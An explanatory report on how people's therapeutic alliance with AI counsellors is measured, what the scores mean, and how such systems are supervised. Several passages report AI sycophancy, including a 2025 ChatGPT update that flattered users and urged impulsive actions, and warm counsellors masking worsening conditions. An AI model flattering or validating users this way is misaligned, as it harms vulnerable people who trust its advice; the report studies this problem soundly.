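# Therapeutic alliance with AI counsellors: measuring it, judging its effects and supervising the system

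## What the therapeutic alliance is and what an AI counsellor changes

The therapeutic alliance is the collaboration between a client and a counsellor. It consists of agreement on the goals of the work, agreement on how to pursue them, and an emotional bond. Researchers also call it the working alliance and have studied it for decades, largely because clients with a stronger alliance tend to do better in therapy. People now form something similar with AI counsellors, which are any conversational AI systems that people use for psychological support, whether or not their makers built them for that purpose.

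### Bordin's three parts

The idea of the alliance began in psychoanalysis, and the psychologist Edward Bordin extended it to other kinds of therapy. In *The generalizability of the psychoanalytic concept of the working alliance* (1979) he named its three features: agreement on goals, assignment of tasks and the development of bonds. Bordin argued that different therapies call for different kinds of alliance, but that the strength of the alliance would prove to be the major factor in change.

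An invented example shows the three parts. A man who has slept badly since losing his job tells his counsellor that he wants to stop worrying. She asks what he would be doing if he worried less. He says he would be applying for jobs again, and they agree on a goal of two applications a week. She then proposes that he set aside a quarter of an hour each evening for worrying and put off any worry that comes earlier. He thinks it sounds daft, so she explains the reasoning. He asks whether he can do it on the bus instead, and they agree on that as a task to try for a week. As he leaves, he says, "I nearly didn't come. I thought you'd be fed up with me." She tells him she isn't, and that she is glad he said so. The bond is his sense that she likes and respects him.

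Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, describe the alliance as a quality that emerges from the whole course of the work, sometimes almost instantly and sometimes over a long period. So no single reply in that conversation is the alliance. The client and therapist share it. Each of them can rate it, as can an outside observer, and their ratings may differ because each sees it from a different position.

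The bond is therefore only part of the alliance. A client can feel liked and understood by a counsellor without the two having agreed on a goal. This can easily happen with a chatbot, which can reply warmly and attentively to the first message before anyone has asked what the conversation is for.

### Three kinds of AI counsellor

A rule-based counsellor matches what the user types to a branch of a decision tree and returns a line that a person wrote in advance. The mental health chatbots Woebot and Wysa at first worked mainly this way, according to *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026). A clinician can read everything such a program can say before any client uses it, but the program has no good answer to anything its writers did not foresee.

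Purpose-built AI counsellors that use a language model generate a new reply each time. A language model is a statistical system that learns patterns from vast amounts of text and produces new text that follows them. Therabot, from Dartmouth College, is one example. Its developers trained it on cognitive behavioural techniques and tested it in a randomised trial with a four-week intervention. No clinician can read all of its possible replies beforehand, so reviewers have to work from samples. Makers of older mental health chatbots now advertise language models too, so a familiar product name doesn't reliably indicate which technology the product uses.

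A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude becomes an AI counsellor when somebody uses it as one. Users usually do not agree on a treatment plan with it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to distress. Even so, Bernaerts and colleagues caution that nobody has adequately validated general-purpose chatbots for safety or effectiveness as mental health support.

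Most people who seek support from AI use general-purpose chatbots. In Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 66% of those who used chatbots for this purpose said they used general-purpose ones, and 29% said they used mental health platforms. Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed two groups of Belgians who already used chatbots for support, and found that 70 of 73 students and 239 of 276 members of the general public used ChatGPT. Both groups were volunteers, so the results show which tools such people choose but are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

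Studies of AI use for emotional or mental health support differ in what they ask and whom they include. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) covers whether people have ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, asked about mental health information or advice in the past year, which includes people who only looked up a symptom. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) covers adolescents and young adults. Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) reports a study that counted only people who use generative AI.

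| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| KFF | US adults, February–March 2026 | AI for mental health information or advice, past year | 16% |
| RAND | US ages 12–21, November 2025 | Chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
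| Gawel | Adults who use generative AI | Emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help | Nearly a third |

Some surveys report higher figures, including one cited by Iraola Iribarren (2026) in *More than 60% people use AI for mental health support*, which found a share above 60%. A narrative review of work from 2024 to 2026, *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, gives an estimate of around 27% of AI users and lists inconsistent terminology among the weaknesses of the evidence. The KFF and RAND figures are a safer starting point for planning a service because both come from nationally representative samples, with clear definitions of what was counted.

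Use is much more common among young people. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), the share falls from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over. RAND's figure for ages 12 to 21 has risen from 13.1% a year earlier and is now close to the share who received professional counselling (19.8%). It represents about 8.2 million people. Use also rises with need. According to Gawel, almost half of generative AI users with severe psychological distress turn to these tools for help.

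### Supervision, oversight, sycophancy and masking

Clinical supervision is the regular review of a therapist's work by a more experienced clinician, to protect clients and to support the therapist and develop their skill. It differs from line management, and many therapists continue it well into their careers. AI tools have no established equivalent. A work group of psychologists, writing in the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026), lists the lack of experience, training and supervision among the ways these tools fall short of a clinician.

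Oversight is a broader term for all the ways people other than the user can see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. A regulator who can demand records has some oversight of an AI counsellor, as do an engineer who can withdraw a faulty update and a parent who knows that their child is using the system.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 leading models, AI systems affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the user described deception or other harm. In the simplest form of sycophancy, the model gives way on a question of fact. A 2025 preprint of the same work (Cheng and colleagues) also describes "social sycophancy", in which the model affirms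 the user's actions, perspective or self-image. This can look like disagreement, as when a user writes that they think they did something wrong and the model replies that they did nothing wrong and chose what was right for them. The reply contradicts the user's words but tells them what they hoped to hear. Personal questions seldom have a correct answer to check against, so neither the user nor the developer can easily spot social sycophancy in a single conversation.

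Masking occurs when a strong alliance keeps harmful advice or a worsening condition from being noticed or reported. Suppose a woman tells an AI counsellor that she has panic attacks in supermarkets, and it suggests that she order her shopping online for a while. She feels relieved and understood. Over the next two months she also gives up buses and then the office, and each time the counsellor kindly tells her that she is right to look after herself. Avoidance is making her condition worse, but she would still rate the service highly. Sycophancy contributes to the masking here, but a blunt counsellor with mistaken advice could do the same damage unnoticed if the client trusted it enough.

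### What changes when the counsellor is a machine

A human therapist has her own view of the alliance, and her rating serves as a check on the client's. If she senses that a client is withdrawing or relying on her too heavily, she can raise it with the client or with her supervisor. An AI counsellor provides no such second view, because even if an operator prompts the model to fill in the therapist's questionnaire, nobody can confirm that the answers are more than plausible text. The psychologists' work group says that even with a full transcript of the therapy, a model has "nothing at stake" in how the patient fares.

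Many clinicians go further and deny that there is a relationship at all. In *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026) analysed written comments from 354 mental health professionals in 25 countries. The most prominent theme was that AI cannot replace the therapeutic relationship, and one group of comments treated what AI offers as a "pseudorelationship". The respondents were a convenience sample with a professional stake in the answer, and Blease and colleagues describe the clinicians' rejection of AI for direct therapy as based partly on evidence and partly on professional assumption. Researchers can study the users' side without settling that dispute. Bernaerts and colleagues, for instance, use the term "digital working alliance" for the relationship between a person and a chatbot, and measure it by asking the person.

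The second view is lost, but the record of the sessions is far better. A supervisor of human therapists often depends on what the therapist remembers and chooses to mention. A text-based AI counsellor produces a transcript of every session, and an operator who keeps the transcripts can search all of them for a particular kind of mistake. Privacy makes it harder to say whether anyone should. About a third of the Belgian students gave anonymity as a reason for using a chatbot, and in KFF's poll 77% of the public were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. The transcripts also can't protect anyone until someone reads them, and people outside the company will usually need its permission, or a legal power, to do so.

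An AI counsellor also changes the scale of possible harm, because a therapist's bad habit affects only her own clients, while a fault in a widely used model can affect everyone who talks to it on the same day. More than 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Bernaerts and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, the latest from July 2025, in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9%. Even so, many people are affected. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* gives the company's 2025 estimates that in a single week 0.15% of users had conversations that indicated heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and another 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent.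 The second group came to 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure, so these figures are rough.

Finally, developers may have trained the counsellor on its users' approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training in which a set of reward signals scores a model's responses and high-scoring responses become more likely. For an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user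 feedback had probably amplified the shift.

The same episode shows that scale spreads both faults and corrections quickly. The update reached ChatGPT's users within about two days. OpenAI then changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, began a full rollback on Monday and finished it in around 24 hours. No professional body could retrain a country's therapists in that time. The risk of training on users' approval does not apply to every AI counsellor. A rule-based program has no such training, and the developer of a purpose-built system can leave users' ratings out of it. Anyone who buys or regulates an AI counsellor should ask which signals the developer used to train it.

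### Why warmth is a doubtful sign of quality

Services and evaluators commonly treat users' warmth towards a counsellor as a sign that the counsellor is good. OpenAI relied on similar evidence in April 2025, when it launched a new model because the small number of users who tried it liked it, even though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. The company later called this the wrong decision. In two experiments reported in a preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants read responses from, or chatted with, a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model about a conflict between people. They also favoured the sycophantic model, rating its responses about 9% higher in quality and trusting it more.

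Surveys also find that most people who use AI for support rate it favourably, and that many don't tell others they use it. Among the young users in RAND's survey, 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, though the researchers note that this may reflect flattery more than the quality of the guidance. About 63% had told nobody that they were using a chatbot this way. Of the 42 Belgian students who were or had been in treatment, 35 had not told their therapist. Among adults in KFF's poll who had used AI for mental health, 85% were at least somewhat satisfied with the responses, and 42% followed up with a mental health professional. Of these users, 62% trusted AI tools to provide reliable mental health information, compared with 16% of people who had not used them for this. Use may build trust, or people who already trust AI tools may be more likely to try them, and a single poll cannot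 distinguish between these explanations.

None of this proves that the advice was bad. In Mental Health UK's polling, 20% of users said that a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis, while 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide. A high rating is consistent with either experience, because users who are doing well will feel warmly towards their counsellor, and users whom it is harming may too. That warmth gives users who are being harmed less reason to complain or tell anyone who could step in.

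Anyone responsible for an AI counsellor therefore has to begin by measuring each of the alliance's three parts separately. The long record of human psychotherapy suggests what a good score should predict, and trials have to establish whether it does so for an AI counsellor. The next task is to find out how a strong bond conceals harm, and to build checks on advice and outcomes that don't depend on users' ratings. Attachment can also affect people outside the conversation, when users resist a correction or shutdown that someone else thinks necessary. Clinical supervision is the established safeguard against comparable problems in human therapy. It helps to know how well it works there before adapting it to a deployed system and deciding who is legally and professionally accountable when it fails.

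## Measuring the alliance with an AI counsellor

An alliance score for an AI counsellor depends on four decisions: which questionnaire to use, how to reword it for a machine, when to give it, and how to handle people who stop answering. Researchers have mostly used questionnaires written for human therapy, replacing "therapist" with the product's name. The resulting scores look directly comparable with those from human therapy, so it matters how researchers produced them.

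### Choosing an instrument

Evaluators most often use the Working Alliance Inventory, Short Revised (WAI-SR). It has 12 statements, four each on goals, tasks and bond, and the user rates each one from 1 to 5. The evaluator averages each set of four to get a subscale score, and all 12 to get the total. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) lists all 12 statements as reworded for the chatbot Wysa. They include "I believe Wysa likes me" (bond), "Wysa and I agree on what is important for me to work on" (goals) and "I believe the way we are working with my problem is correct" (tasks).

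Suppose a user answers the four bond items with 5, 5, 4 and 4, the goal items with 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the task items with 3, 3, 2 and 2. Her bond score is 4.5, her goal score 3.5 and her task score 2.5, for a total of 3.5. Researchers often treat 3.45 or above as a high alliance, so hers counts as high although she doubts that the method will help her. Someone who scores 3.5 on all three parts has the same total but a quite different experience. A developer can also easily raise the total by making the counsellor warmer. If a user's bond score rises from 3.0 to 4.5 and her goal and task scores stay the same, her total rises from 3.0 to 3.5 and passes the threshold, though she agrees with the counsellor about the work no more than before. Evaluators therefore need to report all three subscale scores, whether or not they use the total.

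The 3.45 cutoff is a loose convention that comes from a trial of treatments for chronic tinnitus. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2025) applies it only to bond scores. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026), a follow-up with the same users, describes it as the cutoff for a high alliance on the scale generally.

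The WAI-I, an internet version of the Working Alliance Inventory, suits guided programmes, in which people work through online material with a human supporter. Its bond items concern the supporter, and its goal and task items concern the programme. It fits a service that combines an AI counsellor with human coaching, but users of a fully automated service have no supporter to rate.

The Digital Working Alliance Inventory (D-WAI) is much shorter. Its developers took two items from each subscale of the older inventory and replaced "therapist" with "app", according to the narrative review *Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Fully Automated Mental Health Smartphone Apps*. Users rate each of the six items from 1 to 7, so totals range from 6 to 42. Bernaerts and colleagues used it in their Belgian survey of chatbot users and found mean totals of 26.4 among students and 29.1 among the general public.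 These equal 4.4 and 4.9 per item, where the midpoint is 4, so on average these users leaned only mildly towards agreement.

The D-WAI's six items save time but cannot support separate subscales. *Engagement With Meditation Apps* reports an internal consistency, a measure of how far answers to related items move together, of 0.85 for the whole scale but only 0.40 for the two task items. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. The bond items are also an odd measure of a bond. *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial*, which describes a planned study of an app for adolescents, gives the example "The app encouraged me to accomplish tasks and make progress", and a user could give that item the top rating because of a well-timed reminder. Evaluators who borrow published figures should also check the direction of scoring. In that protocol a high score means a strong alliance, but *The Digital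 Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, 2025) describes a version in which 1 means "strongly agree", so a low score means a strong alliance.

The mobile Agnew Relationship Measure (mARM) is longer, with 25 items rated from 1 to 7. Its developers also began by replacing "therapist" with "app", but then added, removed and reworded questions after talking to clients and health professionals. It covers bond, partnership, confidence, openness and client initiative. Schäfer and colleagues interpret a score of 5 or more as a strong alliance and one below 4 as possibly weak. The openness items justify the extra length for a service that needs to know whether users are holding things back.

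The Session Rating Scale collects feedback after each conversation through four items, scored from 0 to 10, on whether the user felt heard, whether the session covered what they wanted to discuss, whether the approach suited them, and how the session went overall. In *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers*, Wang, Carrington and colleagues (2025) had 28 caregivers talk to four differently built chatbots for five minutes each. The highest-rated chatbot averaged 32.5 out of 40, and the four did not differ significantly on any item. With so few people and such high ratings, the scale could not show whether one design was better.

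Evaluators can also rate transcripts instead of giving clients the questionnaire. The inventory has versions for clients, therapists and observers, and a language model can now act as the observer. In *CARE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 793 sessions of text counselling between Chinese clients and human counsellors. They trained a model on clients' own scores and on written explanations that experts had checked, then tested it on clients it had not seen. The model's ratings correlated with the clients' at 0.52 for goals, 0.50 for tasks and 0.46 for bond. The counsellors' own ratings correlated with the clients' at 0.30, 0.30 and 0.22.

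The model predicted clients' scores better than the people in the room did, but a correlation of 0.5 leaves about three-quarters of the variation in those scores unexplained. When one client arrived late and left early but stayed polite, the model inferred a high level of respect from the polite wording. An AI counsellor's transcripts are full of courtesy on both sides, and Li and colleagues trained and tested the model only on human counselling. A service could use such ratings to pick out conversations for a person to read, but it should not report them as users' scores until it has compared them with users' actual scores on its own transcripts.

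| Instrument | Items | Scoring | Best use with an AI counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAI-SR | 12 | Mean, 1 to 5, with three subscales | Main measure, at spaced intervals |
| D-WAI | 6 | Sum, 6 to 42 | Short surveys, total only |
| mARM | 25 | Mean, 1 to 7, with five parts | Closer study, especially of openness |
| Session Rating Scale | 4 | Sum, 0 to 40 | Feedback after each conversation |
| Transcript rating | Varies | Usually WAI-SR scores | Choosing conversations to review |

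For most services, the WAI-SR is the sensible default because it has usable subscales and the most results to compare with. However, its reputation in human therapy doesn't guarantee its quality. The editorial *Persistence of measurement problems in psychological research* summarises a review of 66 studies of the Working Alliance Inventory, which found that most lacked good evidence for the inventory's measurement properties.

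### Rewording "therapist"

The Wysa study and both studies of Clare, a voice and text chatbot, replaced "therapist" with the product's name in the questionnaire items and changed almost nothing else. This is the right starting point, because every further change makes comparison with human therapy harder, but some of the resulting items are strange. In one, users rate whether Wysa cares about them even when they do things "it does not approve of", which assumes that a program can disapprove. Another, "Wysa and I respect each other", is partly about the user's own attitude, and a polite person can agree with that part whatever they believe about the software.

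The substitution is harder for a general-purpose chatbot because "ChatGPT" may mean the app, its current model or a user's conversations with it. One person may also be rating its convenience while another rates its advice. Before launching a survey, an evaluator can ask a few users to explain each answer aloud. It also helps to record which version of the model each person used. Translation needs similar care. Bernaerts and colleagues had two people translate the D-WAI into Dutch and two others, who had not seen the original, translate it back, but did not pilot the Dutch version.

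Who asks the questions can also affect the ratings. In the Wysa study, the chatbot gave users the questionnaire in the middle of their conversation. Some people will find it awkward to give Wysa a low rating in the chat, and a separate form avoids this problem.

### When to measure, and what to do about dropouts

Researchers have often asked for a first rating within days. In the Clare study, users could give one after a single onboarding call of about three to six minutes. A user can form an impression of warmth in that time but has hardly had a chance to try an exercise. The WAI-SR's usual answers range from "seldom" to "always", and "always" means little after one call. Schäfer and colleagues did not administer the mARM until week four because they assumed that a therapeutic relationship needs sustained contact. A service could reasonably collect the first rating once a user has tried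 at least one exercise, repeat it at four and eight weeks, and record how many conversations the user had had before each rating.

Many users will have left by that time, and Clare is a useful example of how that affects a score. Schäfer and colleagues recruited English-speaking adults through online advertisements between November 2023 and April 2024. Of the 527 people who took the baseline survey, 348 went on to use Clare and rate the alliance three to five days later. Their mean score was 3.76, which describes only those 348. Of these, 53 met the criteria for the four-week analysis, which required continued use and a completed questionnaire, and 21 met the criteria for the eight-week analysis. The follow-up by Schäfer and colleagues gives the early scores of the people who stayed.

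| Clare users | After 3–5 days | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All who rated the alliance (348) | 3.76 | | |
| Stayed to week 4 (53) | 3.20 | 3.40 | |
| Stayed to week 8 (21) | 2.91 | 3.21 | 3.34 |

Scores rise in each row, which follows the same people, but the mean at each point falls from 3.76 to 3.40 to 3.34. Someone who reported only those means would conclude that the alliance fades. The evidence for a rise is thin, because the increase of 0.20 among the 53 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.42, which is compatible with no change.

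Surprisingly, the first column shows that the people who stayed had started with alliance scores well below average. The early mean of the 295 who left before week four works out at about 3.86. According to Schäfer and colleagues, those who left were also more distressed at baseline. So a high early score did not keep people using Clare, and these data don't show what the leavers later thought of it. If their ratings had stayed at 3.86, the whole group would have averaged about 3.79 at week four. If their ratings had fallen to 2.5, the average would have been about 2.64. The observed mean of 3.40 comes only from those who stayed, so it can't show which of these averages is closer to the truth.

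Schäfer and colleagues ran mixed-effects models, which use every available answer instead of only complete sets. WAI-SR scores still rose, but the small rise in the mARM among the 21 almost disappeared. Such models cannot correct for people who left because of something nobody measured, such as a conversation that went badly. The follow-up's participant table is also inconsistent. It lists nobody from Germany among the 53 but three people from Germany among the 21, even though all 21 should belong to the 53. This is another reason not to rely on the small groups.

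An evaluator can do better with little effort by following the same people over time and reporting the number of people at every stage, the first scores of those who left and those who stayed, and how much the result would change under different assumptions about the missing data. A one-question survey for people who delete the app would help more than any statistical model.

### What the studies found

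The largest published set of alliance scores for an AI counsellor comes from Wysa. In December 2021, when Wysa was still mainly rule-based, Beatty and colleagues invited 67,215 new users to take part and analysed responses from the 1,205 who agreed, completed the questions and screened positive for anxiety or depression. Within five days of installing the app, these users gave a mean total score of 3.64, with means of 3.98 for bond, 3.62 for goals and 3.33 for tasks. Of the twelve items, mutual respect scored highest (4.40), and whether the sessions had made the user clearer about how to change scored lowest (2.92).

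Beatty and colleagues compared Wysa's bond score with those from four studies of treatment involving a therapist, which ranged from 3.60 to 4.10, and called it comparable. The claim that people bond with chatbots as they do with therapists rests on this kind of evidence. An earlier study of Woebot, a chatbot its makers have since withdrawn, took the same approach. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, compared users' scores with published figures for other kinds of cognitive behavioural therapy. Neither study had a control group. The comparison studies of human treatment were small, with between 24 and 88 people, and Beatty and colleagues did not test the differences statistically. All of the Woebot researchers and two of the four Wysa researchers worked for the company whose product they assessed.

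The lower task score deserves attention from anyone running a service, but it also occurs with human counsellors. In the human text counselling that Li and colleagues studied, clients also rated bond highest, at 4.07, then goals at 3.89 and tasks at 3.65. The gap between bond and tasks was 0.42 there and 0.65 for Wysa. Because the two services differ in language, country and length of contact, this comparison only weakly suggests that the gap is wider when the counsellor is a program.

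The highest ratings come from a service that also includes a human therapist. Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents*, studied Pat, which supports parents in Argentina and Paraguay between online group sessions with the therapist. Parents rated their alliance with Pat 4.10 at week four, 4.10 at week eight and 4.04 at week twelve. The 54, 43 and 20 parents who answered at those points were largely different people, since most answered only once, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the alliance held steady. Parents may also have credited Pat with some of the therapist's work.

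No dependable pooled estimate exists yet. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care* (Abu-Mahfouz, AlFehaid and colleagues, 2026), a review of reviews, gives an average of 3.36 for conversational agents, with 3.80 for bond. Mostovoy and colleagues cite the same 3.36 as the score for Woebot alone, so the "average" may well rest on one study. The review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* gives a mean of about 3.6 for Therabot. A new service should therefore expect totals between roughly 3.4 and 4.1 from the people who respond, and a score in that range is not evidence that the service is unusually good.

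### What "rapid bonding" means

In these studies, people who had used a chatbot for a few days, and who agreed to answer, gave it high marks on the bond items. This is the source of the claim that people bond with AI counsellors within days, but the studies did not show a bond growing. When 226 of the Wysa users answered again three days later, the total score had moved from 3.64 to 3.75, which was not a significant change. A good first impression or gratitude for a quick reply would produce the same pattern of scores that start high and barely move. High marks on day five are also no evidence of dependence or of distress at losing the service, because the questionnaire has no items on either.

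Xu asked 26 university students to use Woebot for two weeks and Wysa for two, in random order, and interviewed them every week. Eighteen described at least a slight bond with one or both chatbots, and the other eight felt none. Students with low well-being scores formed bonds somewhat less often (7 of 12) than the others did (11 of 14).

The bond depended a great deal on whether the chatbot's style of conversation suited the student. Woebot steered the conversation by offering topics and ready-made replies, while Wysa waited for the user to begin and let them type freely. Some students found Woebot's lead a relief on a bad day. Another felt "very disregarded" when it would not drop a subject, and several bonded with one chatbot and not the other. One student recorded a moment of connection with Wysa, but said that scripted replies and the promotion of paid services later spoiled it. Because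 an average score hides these differences, a service that finds a middling bond score may have one group of users who are well suited to the chatbot and another who are badly suited to it. It should look at the spread of scores before it changes the product for everybody.

An operator also cannot infer the strength of the bond from how much people use the service. Bernaerts and colleagues found that people with higher D-WAI scores used chatbots for support somewhat more often, with correlations of 0.36 among students and 0.26 in the general public. But among the 53 Clare users, those who sent more messages tended to give lower alliance scores. People may write a lot because they feel comfortable, or because the counsellor keeps misunderstanding them.

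### Why the scores may mislead

Ratings bunch near the top of the scale. Pat's mean was 4.10 with a standard deviation of 0.63, so a typical satisfied parent has very little room to give a better score later. Clients of human therapists also rate generously, so the problem predates AI counsellors. This ceiling is a serious problem for evaluators who want to know whether a new version has improved, or whether a flattering counsellor differs from a good one, because both may score above 4.

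The people who answer are also unusually willing to use a chatbot. Fewer than 2% of those whom Beatty and colleagues invited were included in the analysis, partly because of the screening for symptoms. Clare's users had responded to advertisements for a mental health chatbot, which people who find the idea absurd are unlikely to do. A health service that plans to offer an AI counsellor to everyone on a waiting list should expect lower alliance scores.

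An AI counsellor also leaves the user's rating of the alliance without a counsellor's rating to compare it with. That loss may still matter even though counsellors' ratings matched their clients' poorly in the study by Li and colleagues, because a second rating that always agreed with the first would add no information. The nearest substitute is a clinician who reads a sample of transcripts and fills in the observer's version without seeing the user's scores. Researchers on human therapy disagree about whose ratings are worth more. Li and colleagues cite evidence that clients' ratings track outcomes best, while *Observing the Working Alliance in Videoconferencing Psychotherapy for Alcohol Addiction* cites studies that favour therapists' and observers' ratings.

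The most serious doubt is about what the answers mean. A client who says that her therapist respects her is making a claim about another person's attitude, and she could be wrong. When a user says the same of Wysa, she may mean that its messages are courteous, that it never interrupts, or that it really does respect her. Some users know they are talking to a machine. One told Wysa that it was a computer and would never understand being human, then added, "But you are ok". A high rating from that person goes into the same average as a high rating from someone who believes the program cares. Statisticians can test whether a questionnaire's items are related to one another in the same way when people rate a therapist as when they rate a machine. Neither the Wysa study nor the Clare studies did so, and Schäfer and colleagues call for alliance measures validated specifically for AI.

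### Does a digital alliance exist?

Some critics, including clinicians in the study by Blease and colleagues, deny that there is any relationship to measure, and a better questionnaire would not satisfy them. On this view, a program cannot commit itself to a goal and gives up nothing when it "agrees" to a task, so a WAI-SR score for a chatbot measures satisfaction or the human tendency to attribute minds to things. Schäfer and colleagues warn that their own scores may reflect expectations and satisfaction "rather than a reciprocal therapeutic partnership".

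In *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 studies and found no standard concept of an alliance between a chatbot and its user, and mixed evidence on whether one exists. In one study, a conversational program scored much higher on alliance than a self-help book, which suggests that the conversation itself adds to the alliance. But therapists judged the bond the hardest part of therapy for AI tools to achieve, and some users could not form one because the conversation kept breaking down.

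The best reply to the critics is that research on human therapy never measured reciprocity either, but mostly what clients perceived. A bored therapist who hides it well gets the same score on the client's form as one who cares. If perceived alliance was good enough to study in human therapy, researchers can study it with AI counsellors too.

That reply justifies asking the questions. It does less to justify carrying over the conclusions, because a client's perception of a human therapist usually reflects a real person who remembers her, worries about her and may act on that worry. The three parts of the alliance also differ in how well they can be verified. Someone else can check a transcript to see whether a user and a counsellor have settled on a goal and whether the exercises follow from it. A transcript offers no such evidence of a bond on the machine's side, so a bond score is best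 read as a report of how the user feels. Researchers can reasonably keep using the WAI-SR on those terms and call the result "perceived alliance". Whether that perception goes along with getting better is a separate question, which studies such as *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues, 2026) have begun to test directly.

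## What a good alliance predicts in human psychotherapy

Patients who report a stronger alliance with a human therapist tend to be doing better when treatment ends. The link is modest but consistent, with pooled correlations mostly between about 0.2 and 0.3 since 1991. The reason for the link is much harder to establish, because a patient who is already getting better has good reason to think well of her therapist.

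### How strong the link is

The 2018 meta-analysis by Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 studies of adult psychotherapy, with more than 30,000 patients. The average correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.256 to 0.299. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means the alliance predicts the outcome perfectly. Patients with stronger alliances did worse in only 2% of the studies.

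Squaring the correlation gives 0.077, so the alliance statistically accounts for about 8% of the variance in patients' outcomes. This doesn't mean that it produces 8% of the benefit of therapy. The other 92% reflects everything else, including how ill the patients were, what happened in their lives and errors in the questionnaires. An alliance score therefore predicts an individual patient's outcome poorly, narrowing its likely range by only about 4%.

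A correlation is easier to picture as a pair of success rates. Adding half of 0.278 (about 0.14) to 50% and subtracting it from 50% gives 64% of patients doing well with a strong alliance and 36% with a weak one. This conversion assumes that alliance and outcome are true yes-or-no categories with a correlation of 0.278, and that half of all patients have a strong alliance and half do well. In reality, both are matters of degree. If alliance and outcome scores each follow a bell curve and an evaluator splits both at the middle, the share doing well is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, or 59%, in the strong half and 41% in the weak half. This pair is fairer to quote for questionnaire scores. Neither pair means that strengthening a patient's alliance would raise her chances by that much.

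| When patients or others rated the alliance | Correlation (r) | Share of variance | Success rates, yes-or-no categories | Success rates, scores split at the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.278 | 8% | 64% and 36% | 59% and 41% |
| Sessions 1 to 5 | 0.22 | 5% | 61% and 39% | 57% and 43% |
| Last few sessions | 0.30 | 9% | 65% and 35% | 60% and 40% |

An alliance rating from the last few sessions partly reflects how well the treatment has gone, so it correlates with the outcome. Only an early rating leaves time to change the treatment, but early ratings explain about 5% of the variance in outcomes.

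The correlation also varied widely among studies. It was 0.31 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.26 for depression, but only 0.15 for eating disorders and 0.14 for substance use. It did not differ significantly by type of therapy. The studies used 39 alliance questionnaires, and Flückiger and colleagues acknowledge that these probably do not all measure the same thing. In a service for people with alcohol problems, alliance scores will probably predict outcomes less well than the average correlation suggests.

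### Therapy at a distance

The link between alliance and outcome also holds in remote therapy. In their 2018 meta-analysis, Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.275 across 23 samples of therapy by internet, email, video or phone, with 1,178 clients. *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* cites a later meta-analysis of 20 studies that found a lower correlation of 0.20 and no difference between clinicians who wrote to their clients and clinicians who spoke to them. The lack of a difference is encouraging for text-based counselling, but the later analysis did not compare programmes with and without human support. The studies in the 2018 meta-analysis all predate counsellors that use large language models.

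The correlation can also look weak when nearly all patients rate the alliance highly, because there is little variation to compare with outcomes. Knaevelsrud and Maercker (2006), in *Does the Quality of the Working Alliance Predict Treatment Outcome*, studied 48 patients whom two therapists treated online for trauma, through ten writing assignments over five weeks. Those who finished had rated the alliance 5.8 out of 7 on average. The correlations with outcome were only 0.13 to 0.33, possibly in part because nearly everyone gave a high rating.

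If ratings were only half as spread out but the underlying relationship stayed the same, a correlation of 0.278 would fall to about 0.14. Ratings of AI counsellors also bunch near the top, so an operator who finds a weak correlation cannot immediately tell whether the alliance is unimportant or the questionnaire is too coarse to distinguish stronger alliances from weaker ones.

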